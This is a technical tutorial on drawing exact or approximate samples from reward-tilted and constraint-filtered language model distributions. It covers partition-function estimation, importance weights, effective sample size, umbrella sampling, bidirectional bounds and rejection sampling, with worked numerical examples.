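# Sampling from reward-tilted and constrained language model distributions without training a policy

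## Target distributions over whole texts and why they are hard to sample

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. To write a text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the text. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a finished text x gives a(x), the probability that the model writes exactly x. The network therefore defines a probability distribution over whole texts and can also generate samples from it.

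People often want a different distribution from the one a language model learned. They may want only texts that contain a certain keyword, a balanced mix of subjects, or answers that score well with a reward model, which is a second network that grades texts. Developers usually get there by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the network's parameters. They can instead leave the original network, called the base model, unchanged. They then write the distribution they want as a formula over whole texts and sample from it with Monte Carlo methods, which turn random draws from an easy distribution into draws from a difficult one. The formula usually fits on one line, and nearly all the work is in the sampling.

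### Three kinds of target

The formula multiplies a(x) by a non-negative factor that depends on the whole text, giving a score P(x). The sum of P(x) over all texts is the partition function Z, and the target distribution is p(x) = P(x)/Z. Physicists write such scores as exp(−E(x)) and call E the energy, so likely configurations have low energy. This is why such models are called energy-based models. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) apply the term to methods ranging from word embeddings to robot planning.

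The simplest factor is a binary constraint b(x), equal to 1 if the text obeys a rule and 0 if it does not. Then P(x) = a(x)·b(x), Z is the share of the base model's texts that obey the rule, and p is what remains after throwing away all the others. Plenty of other distributions also obey the rule. A model that writes the same valid sentence every time obeys it perfectly. The case for p is that it changes the base model least, where the measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(c‖a) is the mean of log c(x)/a(x) over texts drawn from c, and it is zero only when c and a agree. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For any distribution c that obeys the rule,

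KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) − log Z.

The last term does not depend on c, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when c = p. The target also keeps the base model's relative probabilities among valid texts. If the base model assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" a hundred times the probability of the same sentence with "Africa", and both satisfy the rule, the ratio under p is still a hundred.

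Some requirements apply to a collection of texts rather than to any single text, such as that half of all biographies be about women. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, handle these distributional constraints by fixing the average of a feature φ(x), for instance φ = 1 when a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and again asking for the distribution closest to a. The solution is unique and in ordinary cases has the form P(x) = a(x)·exp(λ·φ(x)). If one in ten of a model's biographies is about a woman, setting exp(λ) = 9 raises their total score from 0.1 to 0.9, equal to that of the other biographies, and Z becomes 1.8. With several features, λ is a list of numbers. To find it, Khalifa and colleagues draw a batch of texts from a, weight each by exp(λ·φ(x)), and adjust λ until the weighted averages reach the required values.

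A reward tilt has the same algebra with a different purpose. Here P(x) = a(x)·exp(λ·r(x)), where r is a reward and λ, the tilt strength, is a dial that the user sets (many papers call it β). For any distribution c,

λ·(mean reward under c) − KL(c‖a) = log Z − KL(c‖p).

The tilted target p maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty, and the maximum is log Z. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same objective, so p is the exact optimum that such training can only approach.

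The exponential comes from using KL divergence as the penalty. Dai and Du show that other penalties, from the family known as α-divergences, replace it with a power of a linear function of the reward, which gives the target heavier tails or assigns some texts zero probability. Using one of these penalties changes the target, but the sampling problem stays the same.

### A worked example, and how to measure distance

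Suppose there are four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. Let λ = log 2 ≈ 0.693 (logarithms throughout are natural), so that each extra point of reward doubles the score.

| Response | Base a(x) | Reward factor | Score P(x) | Target p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.238 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.286 |
| D | 0.05 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.190 |

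The scores add up to Z = 2.1. The mean reward rises from 0.75 under the base model to 1.43 under the target, and the penalised objective rises from 0.520 to 0.742, which is log Z. Always answering D gives the highest reward, but its KL penalty is 3.00 and its objective is −0.916.

In practice the candidates come from a proposal q. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) requires that we can sample from q, that we can compute q(x) for any text x, and that q gives some probability to every text that p does. The importance weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x) then measures how under-represented x is among draws from q. If the base model is the proposal, the weights are the reward factors 1, 2, 4 and 8. The average weight over draws from q is Z, so we can estimate Z from samples.

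Since p(x)/q(x) = w(x)/Z, every distance between target and proposal depends on the weights alone. In the example, KL(p‖a) is 0.248 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) and KL(a‖p) is 0.222 nats. The two values are close here, but they can differ greatly. If the base model satisfies a hard constraint 1% of the time, KL(p‖a) = −log Z = 4.6 nats, while KL(a‖p) is infinite because the base model produces texts to which p gives zero probability. KL(p‖q) is infinite when q can never produce some text that p includes. This case is the dangerous one when sampling p with draws from q, because reweighting cannot recover texts that q never produces.

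Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all texts. It is symmetric and ranges from 0 to 1. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In the example, TVD(p, a) is 0.276, and the event with the largest difference is "the response is C or D", which has probability 0.476 under the target and 0.200 under the base model.

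Both measures are f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average, over draws from q, of f(p(x)/q(x)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u·log u gives KL(p‖q), f(u) = −log u gives KL(q‖p), and f(u) = |u − 1|/2 gives TVD.

### Easy to score, hard to draw

Scoring a text under P takes one pass of the base model over the text and one evaluation of the constraint or reward. Comparing two texts requires only their scores, because Z cancels. For example, D is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable as A under the target, whatever the value of Z. But as Khalifa and colleagues point out, even knowing Z, and so being able to compute p(x) exactly, does not provide a way to sample from p.

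The trouble is that an autoregressive program commits to its first token before it knows how the text will end. For a partial text u, let F(u) be the average factor (constraint or reward) over all the ways the base model might complete it. Drawing from p one token at a time means choosing the next token v with probability

p(v | u) = a(v | u) · F(uv) / F(u).

The network gives a(v | u) directly, but F is hard to compute because it is an average over every possible completion. F of the empty text is Z. The sum is trivial for a four-item menu, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 100 tokens it has around 10^470 terms. Even a simple rule can require such a sum. As *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out, computing the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love" requires summing over all the sequences that could come before it.

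F is easy to compute in a few cases. If the constraint fixes only how the text begins, sampling starts from that beginning and continues as usual. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) adds the case of Markov models, whose next-token probabilities depend on a small, bounded summary of the past. For these models, a dynamic program can tabulate F for every combination of model state and progress through the constraint. Neural networks condition on the entire prefix, so they have no such table.

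### Banning one word

A common shortcut is to ignore F. Suppose the word "bad", treated as a single token, must never appear. At each step the program sets the probability of "bad" to zero, rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, and samples the next token. The output always obeys the constraint, but its distribution is wrong, as Kim and colleagues show with this example.

Suppose half of a model's film reviews open with "Honestly", and 80% of those go on to use "bad" at one particular point. The other half open with "Overall" and never use "bad". Filtering out whole texts that contain "bad" keeps a fifth of the "Honestly" reviews and all of the "Overall" ones, so "Honestly" opens 0.1/0.6, or one in six, of the remaining reviews. With token deletion, "Honestly" still opens half. The total variation distance between the two results is 1/3. Kim and colleagues give a more natural example,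 in which the word to avoid is "malaria". Filtering makes sentences about the risks of mosquitoes rarer from their first words, whereas token deletion changes the probabilities only when the word is about to appear.

At each step, let α be the total probability that the base model gives to the permitted tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that token deletion multiplies the probability of each valid text by one over the product of its α's, whereas correct filtering multiplies the probability of every valid text by the same number, 1/Z. Deletion therefore favours texts for which the constraint removed the most probability along the way. In the review example, it multiplies the probability of each surviving "Honestly" review by 5, when the correct multiplier is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. The error can be corrected by giving each text from the token-deleting sampler an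 importance weight equal to the product of its α's, which the program has already computed.

The distortion can be much larger than in the film reviews. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a grammar that allows 17 of the 32 strings of five binary digits. Each valid string should have probability 1/17, but token deletion gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because it is the only valid string that begins with 0 and the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

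Forcing a word to appear goes wrong in a similar way. Kim and colleagues wanted 30-token texts containing the string "amazing" from Gemma-2B, a small open model that includes it unprompted about 0.23% of the time. Their sampler lets the model write freely and, if "amazing" has not appeared after 29 tokens, makes it the last one. Every output contains the word, but the KL divergence from the target to this sampler is 6.06 nats, compared with about 6.07 (−log 0.0023) for the base model. The two values are close because a text with "amazing" anywhere before the end has the same probability under the sampler as under the base model.

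Fine-tuning on filtered texts fails in a different way. The softmax, the final step of a standard network, gives every token a probability above zero, so a model fine-tuned on a million reviews without the word "bad" can still write it.

### A theorem about what autoregressive models can represent

None of this rules out a cleverer autoregressive model that matches the filtered distribution exactly. For the banned word, Kim and colleagues know of no technique for building such a model and doubt that one exists, but they have no proof. Their proof about filtered distributions in general assumes the conjecture P ≠ NP, where P is a class of problems, unrelated to the score P(x). The conjecture is that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve, where "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If it holds, there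 is a base model with quickly computable next-token probabilities, and a quickly checkable constraint, for which no autoregressive model with quickly computable next-token probabilities can reproduce the filtered distribution. Every standard architecture, including the transformer, computes these probabilities quickly in this sense.

The proof uses 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's variables to true or false satisfies all of its short clauses. Each text consists of a formula, a separator and a proposed setting. For example, the formula might require "x1 or not x2 or x3" and also "not x1 or not x3". The text is valid if the setting is 1 1 0, but invalid if it is 0 1 0, because the first clause fails. The base model can be very crude, as long as it gives nonzero probability to every well-formed text of this kind. The constraint b checks the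 format and then whether the setting satisfies the formula, and both checks are fast. After filtering, a formula can appear at the start of a text only if some setting satisfies it.

If a fast autoregressive model matched the filtered distribution, one could feed it a formula and multiply the next-token probabilities. The product would be positive if and only if the formula had a solution. This would give a fast method for 3SAT, and hence for every problem in NP, which contradicts the conjecture. The argument depends only on which texts have non-zero probability, so it also rules out a fast model that gets that set right but the proportions wrong.

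*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) had already shown a similar limit for energy-based targets in general. It makes a somewhat stronger assumption, but its result holds whatever values the network's parameters take, as long as their number grows only polynomially with text length. More data or longer training therefore does not get around the limit. Both results depend on unproven assumptions. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof, by human or machine.

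In the 3SAT construction, the difficulty is all in the constraint. Pachet and Roy move it into the base model and use a simple constraint, that the text must be exactly L tokens long. Their model writes random binary digits and reads them as a setting for some formula. If the setting satisfies the formula, the model stops at once, and otherwise it writes one more token before stopping. Z for the shorter length is then the fraction of possible settings that satisfy the formula, so computing Z exactly means counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. Real chatbots don't behave like this. The construction rules out a general method that works for every base model, but it doesn't show whether the problem is hard for a particular model and length limit.

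Two further results don't rely on the conjecture, because they count how often a sampler must query the model. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows that a deterministic algorithm that knows the base model only through queries can need 2^(n−1) of them on average to produce a valid string of length n, even when the constraint is as simple as parity. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers a sampler that also has a reward model, which scores unfinished texts and so approximates F. If these scores may be inconsistent by a margin ε from one token to the next, getting within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the target can take on the order of (1+ε)^(2T/3) steps for texts of T tokens, which is about 190 million at ε = 0.1 and T = 300.

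## Estimating the partition function from a pilot sample

Z is the average importance weight over draws from the proposal, so a sample can estimate it. Draw N texts from q, compute w(x) = P(x)/q(x) for each, and take the mean:

Ẑ = [w(x₁) + … + w(x_N)] / N.

This is importance sampling, and the N draws are a pilot sample. Eikema and colleagues reuse the same draws to predict how fast and how accurate a sampler will be before they run it. The estimate is unbiased for any N, even a single draw, meaning that its expected value is exactly Z. A text x is drawn with probability q(x) and contributes P(x)/q(x), so on average it contributes P(x), and these contributions add up to Z. But if q can never generate some of the target's texts, the estimate converges to the total score of the texts that q can generate, and the shortfall can't be detected from the sample.

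The probability of a long text is often too small for single-precision arithmetic, so a program works with log P and log q and exponentiates the log weights only after subtracting the largest one.

The standard error of Ẑ is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the N weights, and the usual 95% interval is Ẑ ± 1.96·s/√N. If a pilot of 100 draws from the four-response menu contains A 50 times, B 30 times, C 15 times and D 5 times, with weights 1, 2, 4 and 8, then Ẑ = 2.1, s is about 1.7, and the interval runs from about 1.77 to 2.43.

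The logarithm of Ẑ is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. With one draw from the base model, the mean of log Ẑ is 0.520, while log Z is 0.742. The gap of 0.222 is exactly KL(a‖p). With ten draws it shrinks to about 0.03. For a fixed target, *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares samplers by their mean log Ẑ, because its distance below log Z is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the sampler's output to the target.

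### Variance and effective sample size

How far Ẑ strays from Z depends on the second moment of the weights, which is the mean of w² over draws from q:

Var(Ẑ) = (E[w²] − Z²)/N.

In the example with q = a, E[w²] = 0.50·1 + 0.30·4 + 0.15·16 + 0.05·64 = 7.3. The variance of a single weight is therefore 7.3 − 4.41 = 2.89. Response D contributes 3.2 of the 7.3, although it has only a 5% chance of being drawn.

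The effective sample size (ESS) puts the same information on a more readable scale:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²).

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all the weights are the same and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest combined. For large N it approaches N·Z²/E[w²], which is 4.41/7.3 = 0.60 of N in the example, so 100 draws are equivalent to about 60 equally weighted ones. The relative standard error of Ẑ is √(1/ESS − 1/N), or 8% for 100 draws. Reducing it to 1% takes about 6,550 draws.

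For a hard constraint with the base model as proposal, every weight is 1 or 0, so the ESS is the number of valid texts in the pilot. For the "amazing" constraint, where Z is about 0.0023, estimating Z with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 43,000 draws. A pilot of 1,000 draws has a one-in-ten chance of containing no valid text, in which case the usual interval is 0 ± 0. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, would then run from 0 to 0.0038, which includes the true value.

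Relative error is the sensible measure of accuracy for an estimate of Z. Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, show that achieving a small relative error in Z takes the same amount of computation, up to constants, as achieving an equally small absolute error in log Z. An error of 0.1 in log Z causes an error of 0.1 nats in any KL divergence computed from it. They count an estimator as good enough if it falls within the chosen relative error with probability at least 3/4. Taking the median of several independent runs raises that probability, because a few extreme estimates have little effect on the median. The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability.

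### Texts that the pilot never draws

All of these error measures use the weights in the pilot, and a pilot can miss the weight that matters most. A pilot of ten draws from the base model has probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 of containing no D. Estimates from pilots without D average 1.7/0.95 = 1.79 instead of 2.1, and estimates from pilots with D average 2.56. The overall average is 2.1, as unbiasedness requires, but any single pilot falls in one group or the other. The pilots without D also seem more reliable because their ESS is higher, at about 0.74 of N.

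With ten draws, the interval is wide enough that little harm follows, but it is easy to construct much worse cases. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that in reward tilting, exponentiating a large but rare reward makes it enormous and the estimate of Z very noisy. Suppose one text in 10,000 has reward 10, all others have reward 0, and λ = 1. The rare texts have weight e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 and contribute 2.2 to a Z of 3.2. A pilot of 1,000 draws misses them about 90% of the time. Every weight is then 1, so the estimate of Z is 1, its standard error is 0, and the ESS is 1,000, the maximum possible.

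Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that this weakness is general. They consider a rule that stops sampling once the estimated variance drops below a tolerance. Whatever the proposal and target, this rule will very probably stop by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, but the sample size needed for an accurate estimate is roughly the exponential of KL(p‖q), which can be arbitrarily large. The theorem's bound on the stopping point is around 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so it is an argument of principle. They also run a simulation in which the proposal is 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for every sample size up to a million and was a misleading measure of the actual error.

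Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest watching the largest weight's share of the total instead, and trusting the estimate once that share, averaged over repeated pilots, falls below a threshold such as 0.01. This works well on the four-response menu. Ten draws with five A's, three B's and two C's give a share of 4/19, or 0.21, which is far above the threshold even though D is missing. The share reaches 0.01 only at around 380 draws, when a pilot is extremely unlikely to miss D. In the one-in-10,000 case the averaging is essential. A pilot of 1,000 that misses the rare texts has a largest share of only 0.001. But about one pilot in ten contains a rare text, whose share is then about 0.96, so the average over many pilots is about 0.09 and the test correctly rejects the estimate. The test can still miss rarer texts, because no statistic computed from the drawn weights can rule out a heavy text that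 was not drawn. If one text in a million has reward 15, the average share for pilots of 1,000 is about 0.002 and the test passes, although nearly every pilot estimates 1 and Z is about 4.3. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, but expect the test to work in many natural problems.

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization changes the target by replacing each reward with its quantile among the base model's own answers to the same prompt. If ties are rare, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is (e^λ − 1)/λ for every prompt and doesn't have to be estimated from a pilot sample. However, the tilt then barely distinguishes answers with close ranks, even if one has a much higher reward, and the quantiles still have to be estimated from samples.

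### More than one proposal

Keeping the original target requires drawing from another distribution as well. The simplest choice is a second proposal that favours the suspect texts, such as the base model prompted to produce them. If the two estimates of Z disagree by more than their intervals allow, at least one pilot has missed something.

Pooling the draws from the two proposals is better than comparing them. Half come from q₁ and half from q₂, and every text gets the weight P(x)/[½q₁(x) + ½q₂(x)], whichever proposal it came from. No weight can then exceed twice what either proposal alone would have given. If q₂ chooses uniformly among the four responses in the example, the weights of A to D become 1.33, 2.18, 3.00 and 2.67, and the ESS rises from 0.60 to 0.91 of N. Ten draws then miss D only 20% of the time, and the estimates that miss it centre on 2.0, close to the true value.

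Umbrella sampling, a technique from computational chemistry, extends the idea to a whole family of tilts. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use it to estimate how often a model produces extremely unusual texts. They sample from the tilted distributions a(x)·exp(λ·r(x))/Z(λ) at several strengths λ₁, …, λ_K. Mild tilts cover ordinary texts, strong ones cover the tail, and neighbouring tilts overlap. The mixture's probabilities contain the unknown constants Z(λ₁), …, Z(λ_K), so those constants appear on both sides of the estimate. With N_k texts from the k-th tilt, the equations are

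Z(λ_j) = sum over all pooled texts x of exp(λ_j·r(x)) / [Σ_k N_k·exp(λ_k·r(x))/Z(λ_k)].

A program guesses the constants, computes the right-hand side, puts the results back in, and repeats until they stop changing. The untilted model's constant is 1 by definition, which fixes the scale.

The four-response menu shows the equations at work. Pool 100 texts from the base model (50 A, 30 B, 15 C, 5 D) with 210 from the target at λ = log 2 (50 A, 60 B, 60 C, 40 D). The equation for Z is

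Z = 100/(100 + 210/Z) + 180/(100 + 420/Z) + 300/(100 + 840/Z) + 360/(100 + 1680/Z).

Starting from a guess of Z = 1, the first round gives 1.19 and the next gives 1.37. The estimates keep rising until they settle at 2.1, where the four terms are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the four scores P(x). D appears 45 times among the 310 pooled texts, so the estimate no longer depends on a few lucky draws.

The method needs samples from the tilted distributions, which the user lacked to begin with. Dorman and colleagues get them approximately from a Markov chain that cuts the current text at a random token, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its reward. They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a small network trained on children's stories, by estimating how often it writes text that a standard readability formula rates as very hard to read. One estimate used 4.2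 million direct draws of 100 tokens each. The other used a similar number of tokens on chains at ten tilt strengths in each direction, plus 200,000 direct draws. This pooled estimate reached probability densities orders of magnitude below those that direct sampling could detect, and its intervals in the tails were much narrower relative to the estimates. Many of the hardest texts were long repetitions of a syllable, to which the model nonetheless gave high probability.

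Dorman and colleagues computed those intervals with a bootstrap, resampling whole chains with replacement 100 times and recomputing everything each time. They resampled whole chains because successive texts in a chain resemble each other and aren't independent evidence. The intervals reflect disagreement between chains, but they don't account for an error that all the chains share because none has run long enough. To check for such an error, they compared estimates from the full chains with estimates from the first half of each. Some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size, so they regard those as probably right to within an order of magnitude.

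A related remedy is annealing, which Guo and colleagues analyse for continuous distributions. It moves from the proposal to the target through intermediate distributions, estimates the ratio of successive normalizing constants at each step, and multiplies the ratios. On the menu, reaching λ = log 2 in two equal steps gives a partition function of 1.366 × 1.538 = 2.1. The ESS is about 0.88 of the sample at each step, against 0.60 for a single jump, but the second step needs draws from the halfway distribution.

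### A bound from above

Exact samples from the target p reveal missed texts most directly, because p produces heavy texts more often than q does, in proportion to their weights. We can replace one of the N draws from q with a draw from p and average the weights as before to get Ẑ. On average, log Ẑ then overestimates log Z, whereas in an ordinary pilot it underestimates it. The swap makes any given set of N texts Ẑ/Z times as likely as in an ordinary pilot. The mean of log(Ẑ/Z) over the altered pilots is therefore a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Over ordinary pilots, the mean is minus a KL divergence.

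With N = 1 in the example, the two means are 0.520 and 0.990, below and above the true value of 0.742. Their difference, 0.470, equals KL(a‖p) + KL(p‖a). This difference shrinks toward zero as the pilot grows.

*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) developed this approach for annealing and similar methods by running the estimator backwards from an exact target sample. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) explains briefly that the backward run estimates the inverse ratio of constants and that the logarithm of that estimate is biased low, so flipping its sign gives an upper bound. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to language models, with a new upper bound for samplers that build text token by token.

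In the one-in-10,000 case, the target gives the rare texts 69% of its probability. A single target draw will therefore probably be one of them, and its weight raises the average over 1,000 draws from 1 to about 23. The gap between the upper estimate of 23 and the lower estimate of 1 shows that the pilot was far too small. The two estimates bound log Z only on average, and the gap can still be small by chance, so the comparison is worth repeating with several target draws.

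The difficulty is getting the exact sample. The 2015 work uses simulated data, and the program that generates the data also produces an exact sample. For a hard constraint, any base-model text that passes the check is an exact sample from p. A reward tilt requires a method such as rejection sampling. A sample from a Markov chain that has not yet reached the high-weight texts cannot be used instead, because the upper bound then fails in exactly the cases where the user needs it.

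### How much accuracy is enough

Some uses of the weights, such as comparing two texts, need no estimate of Z. In a reported divergence, any error in log Z appears at full size. Most published evidence comes from methods between these two cases, which fine-tune a model towards p and need a separate Z for every prompt.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, train a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Their target is the base model's distribution with the failed proofs removed, so Z is the share of the base model's attempts at a theorem that pass. They compared estimating Z from 128 proofs drawn from the base model in advance with estimating it from the 4 proofs that training generates for each theorem anyway, weighted to correct for their coming from the model in training. The larger sample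 had no clear advantage, and they kept the 4-proof estimate.

A pilot of four draws gives a very crude estimate of Z. The base model proves the test theorems about 55% of the time on average, and at that rate the relative standard error of Ẑ is 45% with 4 base-model draws and 8% with 128. For a theorem it proves 5% of the time, the errors are 218% and 39%. Training can tolerate this because a wrong Z changes the ratio of target to model probability by the same factor for every proof of that theorem. This affects how strongly the update pushes on the theorem compared with others, but not the order of its proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues also limit the damage by never letting Ẑ fall below 0.0001 and by capping the training signal from any one proof at 10.

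*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) works out the effect exactly for a simpler rule, in which each correct answer is weighted by one over the pass rate in its own batch of N. The target here, the generating model's own distribution restricted to correct answers, stays the same for any N, but the weight of a prompt that the model solves with probability s becomes 1 − (1 − s)^N. With N = 4, a prompt that the model solves half the time keeps 94% of its weight, and one that it solves once in a hundred tries keeps 4%. With N = 128, the harder prompt would keep 72%. So a small pilot mostly slows learning on hard prompts. Kruszewski and colleagues trained on theorems already filtered for being solvable, which may be part of why 128 draws didn't help. Their comparison covers only one model and one task, and it measures how many theorems the trained model proves, not how close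 the model is to p.

Batch-wise estimates of Z seem to tolerate small samples even better, but the evidence for them is weaker. In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tune on existing responses, weighting each by its exponentiated reward divided by Z. They estimate Z for a prompt by scoring every response in the same small training batch as if it answered that prompt, multiplying each exponentiated reward by the reference model's probability of the response, and averaging the products. With Qwen2.5-7B, batches of 2, 4 and 8 gave average benchmark scores of 67.49, 68.28 and 68.42. Sampling 8 dedicated responses for each prompt gave 68.32 and took far more compute.

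This average differs from the importance sampling estimator. The other responses answer different prompts, and multiplying by their probability is correct (up to a constant) only if the batch is spread uniformly over all possible texts, which Du and colleagues assume. In practice a response to one prompt has almost no probability as an answer to another. The response's own term then dominates the average, and the reward cancels out of the weight when the formula divides by that average. Du and colleagues also found that the variance of the batch-wise estimate falls quickly as the batch grows, but a low-variance estimate can still be biased. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence of how accurately Z has to be known.

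Other methods learn to predict Z instead of estimating it from new samples for each prompt. *FlowRL* (2025) averages the language model's internal representations of the prompt's tokens and feeds the result to a small function that predicts Z and is trained along with the model. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learned Z also tracks how often the model currently answers the prompt correctly, and uses it to choose which prompts to train on next. Predicting Z takes almost no compute per prompt, but the prediction comes without a confidence interval, so checking it on a given prompt still requires a pilot sample.

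## Exact samples by rejection

Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann published in 1951, turns draws from a proposal q into exact samples from p without estimating Z. It needs a cap β at least as large as every importance weight, so that P(x) ≤ β·q(x) for every text x. The program draws a text x from q and accepts it with probability P(x)/(β·q(x)), by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and checking whether u is less than that ratio. If it rejects x, it draws another text and tries again. The online textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* recommends working with logarithms, so the test becomes log u < log P(x) − log q(x) − log β.

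### Why it works and what it costs

On any one draw, the probability of drawing x and then accepting it is

q(x) · P(x)/(β·q(x)) = P(x)/β.

The proposal's probability cancels, so each draw produces x and accepts it with probability P(x)/β. Summing this over all texts gives the acceptance rate, Z/β. The share of x among accepted texts is therefore (P(x)/β)/(Z/β) = P(x)/Z, which is p(x). The draws are independent, so repeating until the first acceptance leaves these shares unchanged.

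On the four-response menu, with the base model as proposal, the largest weight is 8 and so β = 8.

| Response | Base a(x) | Chance of acceptance | Drawn and accepted | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1/8 | 0.0625 | 0.238 |
| B | 0.30 | 1/4 | 0.0750 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.15 | 1/2 | 0.0750 | 0.286 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.190 |

The fourth column sums to 2.1/8 = 0.2625, and the last column matches the target. Each output takes 1/0.2625 ≈ 3.8 draws on average. This average, β/Z, is at least exp(KL(p‖q)), so a proposal far from the target needs many draws whatever the cap.

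The number of draws needed varies a lot from one output to the next. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, bound the chance that n draws all fail by exp(−n·Z/β). The exact value is (1 − Z/β)^n, which is 4.8% for ten draws in the menu example. Sixteen draws give a 99% chance of an output, far fewer than the roughly 6,550 it took to estimate Z to within 1%. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, prove that this gap is general. For a fixed bound on the weights, the number of draws needed to get within total variation distance ε of the target grows as log(1/ε), while the number needed to estimate Z to relative accuracy ε grows as 1/ε².

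A server usually generates many candidates in parallel, and several may pass the test. The sample stays exact as long as the program's choice among them doesn't depend on the texts. Returning whichever accepted text finishes first breaks this condition, because it favours short texts. The program can avoid the problem by numbering the candidates in advance and returning the accepted one with the lowest number.

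### Two cases with a known cap

When the constraint is binary and the proposal is the base model, the largest weight is 1, so β = 1. Rejection sampling then keeps every draw that satisfies the constraint and discards the rest. The accept step needs no random number, and the acceptance rate is Z. For the "amazing" constraint on Gemma-2B, Z is about 0.0023, so each output takes about 435 draws, or about 13,000 generated tokens for a 30-token text.

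With a reward tilt, the weights under the base model are exp(λ·r(x)), so if the reward never exceeds R, the cap β = exp(λR) is safe. For the biographies, the reward is the feature φ, whose maximum is 1, so β = exp(λ). With exp(λ) = 9, the program accepts every biography of a woman and one in nine of the others. Since Z = 1.8, its overall acceptance rate is Z/β = 0.2.

A cap that is too high still gives exact samples, but it wastes draws. In the menu example, suppose we know only that the reward model's scale ends at 5, although no response scores above 3. The cap becomes 2⁵ = 32, and each output takes 15 draws on average instead of 3.8. If the scale ends at 10, the cap is 1,024 and each output takes 488 draws. Each point by which R exceeds the highest reward multiplies the number of draws by exp(λ), so using a single R for all prompts is often wasteful. If every answer to a prompt has reward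 0, the target is the base model and every draw could be accepted, but with a cap of 8 the program rejects seven of every eight draws on average.

Rejection sampling can need many draws even with the smallest valid cap. In the earlier example, in which one text in 10,000 has reward 10 and the rest have 0, that cap at λ = 1 is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, and each output takes about 6,900 draws on average. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, trace the exponential growth in draws with λR to the KL penalty. With a χ² penalty (one of the α-divergences), the weights are linear in the reward, and the number of draws grows only in proportion to λR. This takes far fewer draws when λR is large, but the samples come from a different target distribution.

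### When the largest weight is unknown

When the proposal is a different network from the base model, such as a fine-tuned or prompted one, a bounded reward is no longer enough to bound the weights. They now contain the ratio a(x)/q(x), a product with one factor per token. If q gives each of 100 tokens half the probability that a does, the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰. A length limit guarantees that a largest weight exists, because the number of possible texts is finite, but it may still be impossible to find. Without a length limit, there may be no largest weight. Eikema and colleagues illustrate this with two Poisson distributions over the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, a target with mean 11 and a proposal with mean 10. The weight of count x is e⁻¹·1.1ˣ, which grows without limit, so no cap makes rejection exact even though the two distributions are nearly the same.

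Using the largest weight in a pilot sample as the cap instead can leave the samples far from the target distribution, because the target may put most of its probability on the few texts whose weights exceed the cap. After N pilot draws, the chance that the next draw has a larger weight than all of them is at most 1/(N+1), but this bound applies only to draws from the proposal. In the one-in-10,000 example, a pilot of 1,000 draws usually gives a cap of 1, so the sampler accepts everything and returns the base model's distribution.

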